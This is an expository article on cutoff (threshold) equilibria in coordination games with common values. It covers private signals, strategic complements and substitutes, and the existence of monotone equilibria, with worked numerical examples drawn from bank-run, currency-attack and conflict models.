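# Cutoff Equilibria in Coordination Games with Common Values

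## What is a cutoff strategy in a coordination game with a common value?

In a coordination game, several people choose at the same time, and each gains more from an action if others take it too. Economists use such games to describe bank runs, currency attacks, protests and the spread of new technologies. In most of these cases, nobody knows exactly how good the action is, and each person has only imperfect private information about it. A person using a cutoff strategy acts only if their information is more favorable than some fixed level. In a cutoff equilibrium, everyone follows such a rule, and nobody could do better by changing their own rule while the others keep theirs. Cutoff strategies are also called switching strategies or threshold strategies.

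### Investing together or alone

In the standard case, two players each decide whether to invest in a project. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, take this case from earlier work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Staying out is safe and gives a payoff of 0. Investing gives a payoff of θ if the other player also invests, and θ − 1 if the other stays out. The number θ measures how good the project is and is the same for both players. In the table, the first entry in each cell is the row player's payoff.

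| | Other invests | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. If θ is above 1, a player profits from investing even if the other stays out, so investing is the better choice whatever the other player does. Such a choice is called dominant. If θ is below 0, investing loses money even if both players invest, so staying out is dominant. These two ranges of θ are the dominance regions.

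When θ is between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on what the other player does. At θ = 0.4, for example, two investors earn 0.4 each, while a lone investor loses 0.6. Each player should therefore do what they expect the other to do. Both investing and both staying out are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each player invests with probability 0.6 and is indifferent between the two actions.) Both players prefer the equilibrium with investment, but investing is still risky because the other player might stay out.

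van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, make the danger vivid with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Counted in units of $100,000, this is the investment game with θ = 0.1. They expected many people to hesitate even after talking it over with the other person. Their own version of the game takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can hunt a stag together or chase hares alone. In it the safe action pays x and the risky one pays 1 if both players choose it, so setting θ = 1 − x gives the matrix above. A high x is bad news for the risky action, which is why their players take the risk at low values of x and investors do so at high values of θ.

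### The gain from acting

In the investment game, acting means investing. A player's choice depends on the gain from acting, which is the payoff from acting minus the payoff from not acting. Let A be the share of the other players who act, which is either 0 or 1 with two players. The gain from acting is then θ − (1 − A), which equals θ if the other player acts and θ − 1 if not.

A slightly more general form is

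gain from acting = θ − b(1 − A).

The interaction term b measures how much the gain from acting changes as the share of others who act goes from none to all. In the investment game, b = 1. If b = 0, the others' choices don't affect the gain, and each player should act whenever θ is positive. If b is negative, the game is the opposite of coordination, and each player gains less from acting when more of the others act, as on a crowded road.

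The formula works for any number of players. If 40 of 100 others act, then A = 0.4, and in the investment game a player gains θ − 0.6 by acting. The gain lies between θ − b, when nobody else acts, and θ, when everybody does. If both are positive, acting is dominant, and if both are negative, not acting is dominant. The dominance regions are therefore the values of θ outside the interval between 0 and b.

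Games with different payoffs can have the same gain from acting. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, study a game in which a player who acts gets θ whatever the others do, and a player who does not act gets b times the share of players who do not act. The gain from acting is again θ − b(1 − A), so players have the same incentive to act in both games.

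### Private signals

Real investors do not see θ. Instead, each player i observes a private signal x = θ + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and is independent across players. The signal's precision is τ = 1/σ². Before the signals arrive, all players share a prior belief that θ is normal with mean y and precision τ0. A τ0 close to zero gives a "flat" prior, under which every value of θ is about equally likely. Games with a random state and noisy private observations of it are called global games, a term from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993).

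A player who has seen a signal revises the prior by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of seeing that signal if θ were true, and then rescales so that the total is 1. The revised belief is the posterior. For normal distributions the result is simple. The posterior is again normal, its precision is τ0 + τ, and its mean is the average of y and x weighted by their precisions:

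posterior mean of θ = (τ0·y + τ·x) / (τ0 + τ).

For example, suppose the prior has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so τ0 = 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5, so τ = 4. A player who sees x = 0.5 has a posterior mean of (1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6 and a posterior precision of 5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.45. The posterior mean is slightly above the signal because the prior mean is higher than the signal. With a flat prior, the posterior mean would equal the signal.

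The same signal also helps a player predict the other player's signal, which is θ plus independent noise. For the player who saw 0.5, the other's signal therefore has mean 0.6 and variance 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45, or a standard deviation of about 0.67. Yildiz's *Global Games* gives the beliefs about θ and about the other's signal for the normal case. A player needs both because the gain depends directly on θ and also on A, which depends on what others have seen.

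The main change from the game with public θ is that players are no longer sure of each other's beliefs. A player whose signal is 0.5 may be fairly sure that θ lies between 0 and 1, but she cannot be sure that the other player thinks so, and she is even less sure that the other player thinks she thinks so. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, calls this a failure of common knowledge, which is one way to understand why the game with signals can have fewer equilibria than the game without them.

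### Strategies, equilibrium and the cutoff

When players have private signals, a strategy is a function that assigns an action to every signal a player might receive. A strategy is a best response to the others' strategies if, at every signal, it picks an action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior. In the running example, a best response is to act when the expected value of θ − b(1 − A) is positive and not to act when it is negative. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest.

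A player using a cutoff strategy acts if their signal x is above a single number k, the cutoff, and does not act if x ≤ k. What the player does at exactly k doesn't matter, because a signal equal to k has probability zero. Other strategies can be more complicated, such as acting only on signals between 0.2 and 0.9. Always acting and never acting are the limiting cases, with k at minus and plus infinity. A lower cutoff means acting on more signals. An equilibrium in which all players use the same k is symmetric.

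Once everyone uses a cutoff, the share who act, A, depends only on θ and the noise. In a very large population with k = 0.5, noise of 0.5 and a true θ of 0.6, about 58 percent of players have a signal above 0.5. Players don't know this share because they don't know θ, but each can work out its expected value, which equals the probability that any one other player acts. Since the gain is linear in A, this expected value is all a player needs to know about the others' actions. Morris and Shin therefore conclude that the exact number of players makes no difference to the symmetric equilibria of the linear game, so calculations for two players carry over to a large population.

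With b = 1 and the prior and noise from the hand computation, suppose the other player uses the cutoff k = 0.5. A player who sees exactly 0.5 expects θ to be 0.6 and thinks the other will act with probability 56 percent, so her expected gain from acting is 0.6 − 0.44 = 0.16. She strictly prefers to act, and so does a player with a signal slightly below 0.5. Since that player would stay out under a cutoff of 0.5, a common cutoff of 0.5 is not an equilibrium under these beliefs. In a symmetric cutoff equilibrium, a player whose signal equals the cutoff must be indifferent. This happens at k ≈ 0.27, where the expected θ and the probability that the other stays out are both about 0.41. With a flat prior, the cutoff in the same game is 0.5.

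For a cutoff strategy to be optimal, the player must be indifferent at the cutoff k, and she must also prefer to act at every signal above k and to stay out at every signal below it. Whether she has these preferences depends on how her two beliefs change together as the signal rises.

### Common values and private values

So far, the payoff has depended on θ itself, which is the same number for all players. This is a common value. For example, a bank's health determines what every depositor who stays will get, and each depositor has some information about it. With a private value, the payoff depends on something particular to the player. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) gives the example of firms considering a new technology. Each firm knows what the technology is worth to it, and it also benefits if more firms adopt.

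The private-value version replaces θ with the player's own signal x, so her gain from investing is x − b(1 − A). The signal still helps her guess what others will do, because all the signals centre on the same θ, but she already knows what the project is worth to her. In the example above, a project with a private value is worth exactly 0.5 to a player who sees 0.5, and her expected gain against the cutoff 0.5 is 0.06. With a common value, her expected gain is 0.16, because the prior gives her reason to think that the project is better than her signal suggests.

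### Where such games occur

Currency attacks are the best-known application. Speculators decide whether to sell a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed. An attack makes money if enough others join in to force a devaluation, and loses money otherwise. Here θ is the strength of the economy, so a high signal is a reason not to attack, and "acting" must mean not attacking for the cutoff rule to keep its form. In a bank run, acting similarly means leaving one's money in the bank. Morris and Shin also treat lenders who decide whether to renew a loan to a project that fails if too many of them pull out. Basak and colleagues list protests, competing platforms, tax havens and the reporting of sexual misconduct among the uses of this class of games. The running example simplifies several of these applications, because its gain rises in a straight line while theirs jumps at a critical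 share of participants.

Economists care about the cutoff because knowing which one depositors follow lets them study how likely a bank run is and what would make it less likely. Anand and König (2026) note in *Multiple equilibria?* that the classic models of bank runs, currency attacks and sovereign debt crises allow both a good and a bad outcome for the same fundamentals, which captures fragility well but limits the models' use for policy.

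That helps only if the theory narrows down the cutoffs, which private signals do not guarantee. A two-person bank run from Basak and colleagues has the same payoffs as the investment game, with staying in the bank in place of investing. θ can be −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, and each depositor's signal is one of the same three numbers. Suppose the middle state has probability 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and signals are right nine times in ten, with errors split evenly and independent between the two depositors. A depositor who sees 1.5 should stay and one who sees −0.5 should run, whatever the other does. A depositor who sees 0.5 expects θ to be 0.5 and believes with probability 0.87 that the other has also seen 0.5. If depositors with that signal stay, the other runs with probability about 0.07, and the gain from staying is 0.43. If they run, the other runs with probability 0.93, and the gain is −0.43.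 So "stay at 0.5 or above" and "stay only at 1.5" are both cutoff equilibria, while in the normal example only one cutoff passed the test. Which cutoffs can be equilibria depends on the interaction term and on what a signal reveals about other people's signals.

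## What does the sign of the interaction term decide?

The interaction term b follows from the payoffs of any game with two players and two actions. Let u(1, 0) stand for a player's payoff when she acts and the other player does not, with her own action written first, and read u(1, 1), u(0, 1) and u(0, 0) in the same way. If the other player acts, her gain from acting is u(1, 1) − u(0, 1). If the other does not, it is u(1, 0) − u(0, 0). The interaction term is the difference between these two gains:

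b = [u(1, 1) − u(0, 1)] − [u(1, 0) − u(0, 0)].

In the investment game this gives θ − (θ − 1) = 1. Any payoff from acting that doesn't depend on the other player's choice, such as θ or a fixed cost, appears in both brackets and cancels. Any effect of the other player's choice on her payoff that doesn't depend on her own action cancels inside a bracket. Only the part of the payoff that depends on the two actions together remains. The actions are strategic complements if b is positive and strategic substitutes if b is negative.

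### A stag hunt, an entry game and a prisoner's dilemma

The investment game is a stag hunt, and its b is positive. Entry into a market usually has the opposite sign. In *Uniqueness, stability and comparative statics for two-person Bayesian games with strategic substitutes* (2019), Dekel and Pauzner give an example in which two firms decide whether to invest in a product. A firm earns a monopoly profit if it invests alone, a smaller duopoly profit if both invest, and nothing if it stays out. Suppose the monopoly profit is 10, the duopoly profit is 4 and investing costs 6. A lone investor gains 4 and an investor with a rival loses 2, so b = −6, which is the fall in profit from monopoly to duopoly. The cost of investing doesn't affect b. Dekel and Pauzner get the same sign from a choice of careers, because a high salary adds less to a person's well-being if their spouse already earns one.

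My example for the prisoner's dilemma is the conflict game in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012). The leaders of two countries each choose a hawkish action, such as sending troops to a disputed territory, or a dovish one. The table gives the row leader's payoffs.

| | Other is hawkish | Other is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawkish** | −c | μ − c |
| **Dovish** | −d | 0 |

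Here c is the leader's cost of being hawkish, μ is the benefit of being more aggressive than the opponent, and d is the loss from being dovish when the opponent is hawkish. If "acting" means being hawkish, the gain from acting is d − c against a hawk and μ − c against a dove, so b = d − μ. When c is positive but below both d and μ, each leader does better by being hawkish whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual peace to mutual aggression. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and b can have either sign in it.

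| Game | Gain if the other acts | Gain if the other does not | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: investing at θ = 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Entry: profits of 10 and 4, cost 6 | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: μ = 3, d = 4, c = 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: μ = 4, d = 3, c = 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In both versions of the prisoner's dilemma the gain is positive in each column, so the sign of b doesn't change what anybody does. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, accordingly treat the prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt, or a game of chicken, in which hostility has grown so extreme that war is dominant. (Chicken is the game in which each side wants to be aggressive only if the other backs down.)

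The sign of b also doesn't determine the spillover, which is the effect of others' actions on the level of a player's payoff. In the conflict game, every leader is worse off if the opponent is hawkish, because d and μ are both positive, but b can be positive or negative. The spillover matters for comparing equilibria.

### Where the terms come from

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). Firms' choices are complements if more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher output, raises its rivals' marginal profit, and substitutes if it lowers it. In the textbook cases, prices are complements and quantities are substitutes.

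When firms choose prices and quantities on a continuous scale, the counterpart of b is the cross-partial derivative of the payoff, the rate at which a player's marginal payoff changes with the others' actions. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, shows in a simple model that the sign of this derivative determines whether a player's best reply slopes up or down. With only two actions, the difference of differences replaces this derivative. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, call the property that covers both cases "increasing differences".

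### The belief threshold

Let a be the gain from acting when nobody else acts. In the running example a = θ − b, and the gain can be written as a + bA. With a player's expectations in place of A and θ, her expected gain is

a + b·E[A],

which is zero when E[A] = −a/b. This expected share of others acting is the belief threshold. To find out when she acts, we solve a + b·E[A] ≥ 0 for E[A], which means dividing by b. Dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the sign of b matters:

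- if b is positive, she acts when E[A] is at or above −a/b;
- if b is negative, she acts when E[A] is at or below −a/b.

If b = 1 and a player expects θ to be 0.4, then a = −0.6 and the threshold is 0.6, so she invests only if she expects at least 60 percent of the others to invest. Her expected gain from investing is 0.1 if she expects 70 percent to invest and −0.1 if she expects 50 percent. In van Damme and Carlsson's bet, where θ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so a person should accept only if at least 90 percent sure that the other will.

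Now suppose b = −1 and the expected θ is −0.4. This could describe a road worth 0.6 to a driver when it is empty and −0.4 when everybody uses it. Here a = 0.6 and the threshold is again 0.6, but the same belief leads to the opposite choice. A driver who expects 70 percent of the others on the road has an expected gain of −0.1 and stays at home, while one who expects 50 percent has an expected gain of 0.1 and drives.

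If b = 0, there is no belief threshold, and the player acts whenever she expects θ to be positive. Her cutoff is the signal at which her posterior mean of θ is zero, which is 0 with a flat prior and −0.25 with the earlier prior of mean 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5.

A threshold can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case no belief about the others will change her choice. This happens in the dominance regions of the investment game. In the first prisoner's dilemma in the table, the threshold is −2, so every expected share is above it.

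### Which side of the signal cutoff

The cutoff k is a signal value, while the belief threshold is an expected share of players who act. Players act above k if the expected gain rises with the signal, and below k if it falls. In the running example, θ enters the gain with a plus sign for every b, so good news about θ is a reason to act whether actions are complements or substitutes.

In the conflict game, whether leaders are hawkish above or below the cutoff depends on the scale used to describe them, so it reveals little about b. In the 2012 version, each leader privately knows the cost c, the gain falls as c rises, and a leader is hawkish if c is at or below a cutoff. The 2009 version is the same game but describes leaders by their hostility, which equals μ − c in the notation used here, so they are hawkish above a cutoff. In a technology game from Vives, firms benefit from each other's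 adoption, so b is positive, and they adopt when their cost is below a cutoff.

The interaction term affects the cutoff indirectly when signals are correlated. A player with a higher signal expects the others to have higher signals too, and therefore to act more often. If b is positive, this adds to her reasons to act. If b is negative, it works against the direct effect of good news. When the correlation and the negative interaction are both strong, her expected gain can fall as her signal rises, so cutoff strategies may no longer be best replies. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 example, a very hostile leader is so sure of facing another hawk, and so afraid of war, that he is more inclined to be dovish than a milder leader.

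### How one player's cutoff answers another's

Suppose each player's best reply is a cutoff strategy, and one player raises her cutoff, so she acts on fewer signals. If b is positive, the other player gains less from acting, so he needs a better signal to act and raises his own cutoff. If b is negative, he gains more from acting and lowers his cutoff.

In the running example, with a flat prior and noise of 0.5, a player who sees x expects θ to be x and thinks that the other's signal is normal around x, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. He is indifferent when x equals b times the probability that the other's signal is below her cutoff. With b = 1, his best reply to a cutoff of 0.5 is also 0.5, and if she raises her cutoff to 1, his best reply rises to about 0.68. With b = −1, his best reply to −0.5 is −0.5, and if she raises her cutoff to 0, his best reply falls to about −0.90. With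 b = 0, his best reply is 0 whatever her cutoff is.

The conflict game has a simple formula for the reply because the two leaders' costs are independent. If the opponent is hawkish at costs up to x, and F(x) is the probability of such a cost, the best reply is to be hawkish at costs up to

μ + (d − μ)F(x).

The slope of this function in x has the same sign as b = d − μ. Suppose costs are uniform between 0 and 10. With μ = 2 and d = 6, raising the opponent's cutoff from 3 to 5 raises the reply from 3.2 to 4. With μ = 6 and d = 2, the same change lowers the reply from 4.8 to 4. Replies rise with the opponent's cutoff under complements here too, even though leaders act below the cutoff instead of above it, because both cutoffs are measured on the same scale.

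### Hawks, doves, coordinators and opportunists

Baliga and Sjöström sort leaders into four types by comparing c with μ and d. (A leader whose cost exactly equals one of these is a borderline case.)

- Dominant strategy hawks have a cost below both μ and d and are hawkish whatever they expect.
- Dominant strategy doves have a cost above both and are always dovish.
- Coordination types have a cost between μ and d, with μ the smaller number. They want to be hawkish against a hawk and dovish against a dove.
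- Opportunistic types also have a cost between the two, but with d the smaller number. They are hawkish against a dove and back down against a hawk.

Coordination types can exist only under strategic complements (d > μ), and opportunistic types only under strategic substitutes (d < μ). When μ = 3 and d = 4, a leader with c = 3.4 is a coordination type, and is hawkish if the probability of facing a hawk is at least 0.4. When μ = 4 and d = 3, the same leader is an opportunistic type, and is hawkish if that probability is at most 0.6.

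The running example has the same four classes, with θ in place of the private cost. Players are coordination types when b is positive and θ is between 0 and b, and opportunists when b is negative and θ is between b and 0. Because θ is common to everyone, all players belong to the same class at any given θ, even if their signals lead them to disagree about which one, whereas in the conflict game, where costs are private, a dominant hawk can face a coordination type.

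The sign of the interaction term also determines who can manipulate a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who knows the type of country A's leader and can only send a public message. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000. Hawkish and dovish extremists both want country B to be dovish, but effective messages make B more hawkish. An extremist accepts this only if A moves in the direction the extremist wants. Hawkish extremists are therefore effective under complements, where A also becomes more hawkish, and dovish extremists under substitutes, where A backs down. The model assumes that everyone knows whether actions are complements or substitutes, although the results survive a small amount of doubt about it.

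### Renaming the actions

The sign of b depends on which of the two actions we call "acting". In the investment game, we could say that "acting" means investing for player 1 but staying out for player 2. Player 1's gain from acting is then θ − 1 if player 2 "acts" and θ if not, so b = −1. Player 2's gain is −θ if player 1 invests and 1 − θ if not, so her b is also −1. The game now has strategic substitutes, but its two pure equilibria are the same, only renamed. If "acting" means staying out for both players, each player's gain from it is 1 − θ if the other stays out and −θ if the other invests, so b is 1 again.

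Neary (2026) proves this for general payoffs in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* Renaming a player's own actions reverses the subtraction inside each bracket of the formula, and renaming the other player's actions swaps the two brackets. Each change multiplies b by −1, so making both leaves b unchanged. In matching pennies, one player wants the actions to match and has a positive b, while the other wants them to differ and has a negative b. Renaming always flips both signs or neither, so no choice of names turns it into a game of complements.

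When three players all affect one another, renaming actions can't flip the sign of b between every pair. At least two of the players will either both have their actions renamed or both keep them, and b keeps its sign between those two. Neary shows that the flip works only if the players form two groups and each player affects only members of the other group, as buyers and sellers might. Games of complements always have a pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomizing, but games of substitutes outside such networks can lack one. For example, if three players sit in a circle and each wants to do the opposite of the player on their left, somebody is always dissatisfied.

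Even with two players, renaming one player's actions destroys the symmetry of a symmetric game, as Dekel and Pauzner point out. A symmetric game of substitutes may have one equilibrium in which player 1 uses a low cutoff and player 2 a high one, and another with the roles swapped, even if neither cutoff is an equilibrium when both players use it. This cannot happen in a symmetric game of complements. In a common-value game, renaming also makes player 1's gain from "acting" rise with θ while player 2's falls, so good news makes player 1 more inclined to "act" and player 2 less. *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information* (Baliga and Sjöström 2007) notes that the two kinds of two-player game are fully equivalent when payoffs are known, but that with private information, games of substitutes need an extra condition to rule out equilibria without cutoffs.

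Vives and Vravosinos warn more generally that if researchers may order each player's actions after finding the equilibria, most games count as games of complements, and the label has little predictive value. In the running example, "acting" means the same thing for every player, which fixes the sign of b.

### Finding the sign in practice

In some games, economists can derive the sign from more basic facts. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models two risk-averse countries that bargain over a contested resource. Their actions are complements if conflict causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise.

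Empirical researchers have often assumed the sign. *Identification of discrete choice models* (2017) notes that one line of work on estimating entry games assumes the researcher knows whether the actions are complements or substitutes. But measured interactions can differ between players in the same setting. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms' prices were strong complements to their competitors' prices, while small firms showed no complementarity. Baliga and Sjöström (2012) cite work on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by Jaeger and Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. If that is right, b is positive for Israel and zero or negative for the Palestinians, so neither "complements" nor "substitutes" describes the conflict as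 a whole.

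## Why is a cutoff the best reply to a cutoff when actions are complements?

Suppose b is positive and all the other players act only on signals above k. Write m(x) for the posterior mean of θ of a player who sees the signal x. She thinks that any other player's signal is normal with mean m(x) and a standard deviation s that is the same whatever she sees. Another player stays out if his signal is at most k, so her expected gain from acting is

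m(x) − b·Φ((k − m(x))/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a flat prior, m(x) = x and s = √2·σ.

To see how the gain depends on her own signal, hold k fixed and raise x.

1. Her estimate m(x) rises. This raises the gain directly.
2. She also expects the others to have higher signals, so the probability Φ that another player stays out falls. Because b is positive, this raises the gain too.
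3. If x is very low, m(x) is below 0, and the gain is negative even if everybody else acts. If x is very high, m(x) is above b, and the gain is positive even if nobody else does.
4. The gain is continuous, always rising, negative at one end and positive at the other. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, from below.

She stays out below the crossing point and acts above it, which is a cutoff strategy. The sign of b matters only in step 2.

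Suppose b = 1, the prior is flat, the noise is 0.5 and the others use the cutoff 0.5. A player who sees a signal of 0.5 has an expected gain of zero. A player who sees 0.7 has an expected gain of about 0.31, of which 0.20 comes from the higher estimate of θ and 0.11 from the greater chance that the others act.

### What the proof needs from signals and payoffs

Steps 1 and 2 hold for normal signals, but not for every kind of noise. In general, they rely on affiliation. For any two values of θ and any two values of a signal, affiliation requires the density of (high, high) times that of (low, low) to be at least the density of (high, low) times that of (low, high). A similar inequality must hold when the others' signals are included. A higher signal is then evidence of a higher θ and of higher signals for the others.

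When a signal is θ plus independent noise, affiliation requires the logarithm of the noise density to be concave. Normal noise meets this condition, but very fat-tailed noise doesn't, since a player may attribute an extremely high signal to noise and her estimate of θ can fall as the signal rises. Cutoff rules also appear as equilibria without normal noise, as in *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025), where each player observes a random count whose average depends on the state.

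Step 3 relies on the dominance regions. Because θ can be below 0, a player stays out at some signals even if she expects everybody else to act, and because θ can be above b, she acts at some signals even if she expects to be alone. Her reply to any cutoff, including "always act" and "never act", therefore lies between the signal at which m(x) = 0 and the signal at which m(x) = b. With a flat prior these signals are 0 and b.

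Without the upper region, never acting can be an equilibrium. In *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt give the example of two officers who each decide whether to join a coup. The coup succeeds only if both join, and its value θ is unknown. An officer who is sure the other will stay loyal should stay loyal too, however high θ is, so there is always an equilibrium without a coup.

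If the other officer does use a finite cutoff, the best reply is still a finite cutoff, although the gain need not rise at every signal. Let P be the probability that the other officer joins, E the expected value of the coup given that he joins, w the payoff of an officer who stays loyal while the other joins, and μ the cost of joining alone. The gain from joining is

P·(E − w) − (1 − P)·μ.

If E is below w − μ, the gain from joining is lower with the other officer than without him, so a higher P reduces it, and the gain can fall as the signal rises. But the gain can be zero only if E is above w, since the second term is a loss. From that signal on, a higher signal raises both P and E, so the gain stays positive. This property, that the gain never returns to zero after turning positive, is called single crossing. It is weaker than a gain that always rises, and it is enough to make the best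 reply a cutoff. (The officers' actions are complements only when θ is high enough, which opens the way to equilibria of another kind, taken up later.)

### The player whose signal equals the cutoff

In a symmetric cutoff equilibrium, the best reply to k must be k itself. Since the gain crosses zero only once, this happens exactly when a player who sees k is indifferent:

m(k) = b·Φ((k − m(k))/s).

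The left side is what she expects the project to be worth, and the right side is b times the probability that another player stays out. With a flat prior, m(k) = k, so the probability is Φ(0) = 1/2. A player at the cutoff thinks that any other player is equally likely to have a higher or a lower signal. The condition becomes

k = b/2.

In the investment game this gives a cutoff of 0.5. The noise cancels, so the cutoff does not depend on how precise the signals are.

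With a proper prior, a player whose signal is at the cutoff no longer thinks another player's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. If the prior mean y is above k, she expects the others to have better signals than hers. In the earlier example with y = 1, at the equilibrium cutoff of 0.27 she thinks another player acts with probability 0.59, so a worse signal is enough to make her indifferent.

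At least one solution always exists, because the left side is below 0 for a very low k and above b for a very high k, while the right side always lies between 0 and b. There may be more than one solution, because both sides can rise with k. Raising one player's signal while the others' cutoff stays fixed always raises her gain. But if their cutoff rises with her signal, they act on fewer signals, and this can outweigh the better news. So each cutoff has only one best reply, but several cutoffs may be best replies to themselves. The number depends on the prior and the noise.

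Solving the indifference condition gives a best reply only because we have shown that the gain crosses zero once. Lukyanov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, studies a currency attack in which a hidden defender steps in only at intermediate signals. The traders' incentives then need not change steadily with their signals. A trader who is indifferent at the cutoff might still want to deviate from the cutoff rule at another signal, so Lukyanov adds conditions under which the cutoff is a best reply. For one set of parameters, he proves that exactly three symmetric cutoff equilibria exist.

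### Equilibria in more general games

The same reasoning works for games with more actions and with players who differ. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, calls a strategy nondecreasing if higher types never choose lower actions, where a player's type is her private information (her signal in the running example). Athey's single crossing condition requires that, when a player's opponents all use nondecreasing strategies, a player who prefers a higher action to a lower one would still prefer it if her type were higher. Athey proves that a game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium in nondecreasing strategies if it satisfies this condition.

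Her proof describes each strategy by its "jump points", the types at which the player moves up to the next action. With two actions, the only jump point is the cutoff. An equilibrium is a list of jump points that is a best reply to itself, and a fixed-point theorem shows that one exists. In the running example with a flat prior, the best-reply cutoff is a continuous function of the others' cutoff, with values between 0 and b. Its graph over that interval must therefore meet the diagonal, where the cutoff is a best reply to itself.

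Athey's theorem covers private and common values, including auctions for mineral rights, where each bidder has a signal of the deposit's value. It doesn't require strategic complements, though they are one way to meet its single crossing condition. The condition holds when types are affiliated and payoffs have complementarities among all the actions and between each player's action and everybody's type. Reny (2006), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, later showed that the only role of single crossing in such proofs is to help ensure that players have monotone best replies.

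Affiliation alone does not guarantee single crossing. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) contains an example with affiliated values in which single crossing fails, even though the other bidder uses a monotone strategy. Some combinations of values are impossible in this example, and trying to fix this by giving them a little probability can destroy affiliation.

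An equilibrium in nondecreasing strategies can also fail to survive small mistakes. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) gives an example with two players, two actions each and types spread evenly between 0 and 1. The game satisfies Athey's condition and has a single monotone equilibrium, with cutoffs of 4/5 and 7/8. But when player 2 uses the cutoff 7/8, every type of player 1 is indifferent, so any cutoff is a best reply for player 1. If player 2 makes even very rare mistakes, the indifference disappears, and player 1's low types prefer the higher action while the high types prefer the lower one.

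The problem arises because single crossing restricts only the sign of the gain from a higher action. He and colleagues rule it out by requiring that this gain not fall as the type rises. This condition holds in the running example for every positive b. They prove that a game of complements with affiliated types always has a monotone equilibrium that survives small mistakes.

### The largest and smallest equilibria

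Vives and Van Zandt, in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, prove a stronger result for games of complements. Such a game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, both monotone in type, if the gain from a higher action also increases with every player's type and a player's beliefs about the others' types shift upward as her own type rises. With two actions, the equilibrium in which players act on the most signals and the one in which they act on the fewest are therefore both cutoff equilibria.

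The proof is constructive, and an example from Shadmehr and Bernhardt shows how it works. Two players decide whether to invest, and each player's own signal x is what the project is worth to her. Staying out pays h, and a lone investor loses the miscoordination cost b, so the gain from investing is

x − h − b(1 − A).

Both θ and the noise are standard normal, b is about 10.90 and h is about −5.45, which is −b/2.

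If the other player always invests, the best reply is to invest on signals above −5.45, where the project is worth more than the safe payoff. With complements, a player invests less when the other invests less, so in any equilibrium nobody invests on a signal below −5.45. The other player therefore sometimes stays out, and the best reply to a cutoff of −5.45 is a cutoff of about −5.32. Nobody invests below that either. Repeating the step gives −5.29, and the cutoffs settle at about −5.28, which is a best reply to itself. This is the largest equilibrium, and no equilibrium of any kind has a player investing on a lower signal.

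If we start from a player who never invests, the same procedure lowers the cutoff from 5.45 to about 5.28, which is the smallest equilibrium. In every equilibrium, players invest on all signals above this value.

Vives and Vravosinos note that most global games are games of this type, which explains why their extreme equilibria are cutoffs. For the same reason, the lowest and highest solutions of the indifference condition bound all equilibria, including those without cutoffs. If the condition has only one solution, there is only one equilibrium. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) extends the study of complements to a continuum of players who need not share a prior, and proves that equilibria exist in that setting. This is useful because models of bank runs and currency attacks usually have very many players.

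### An equilibrium with switches at −5, 0 and 5

Between the two extremes there can be equilibria that are not cutoff equilibria. In the game just described, a cutoff of 0 is also an equilibrium, and so is investing if the signal is between −5 and 0 or above 5 and staying out otherwise. To check the second strategy, suppose the other player uses it. A player who sees x thinks the other's signal is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1.5. The table gives the probability that the other stays out, which happens when their signal is below −5 or between 0 and 5, and the resulting gain.

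| Own signal | Probability that the other stays out | b times this probability | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.041 | 0.45 | 0 |
| −2.5 | 0.155 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.45 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.845 | 9.21 | −1.26 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 10.45 | 0 |

The player is indifferent at the three switches, −5, 0 and 5. She prefers to stay out below −5, invest between −5 and 0, stay out between 0 and 5, and invest above 5, so the strategy is a best reply to itself.

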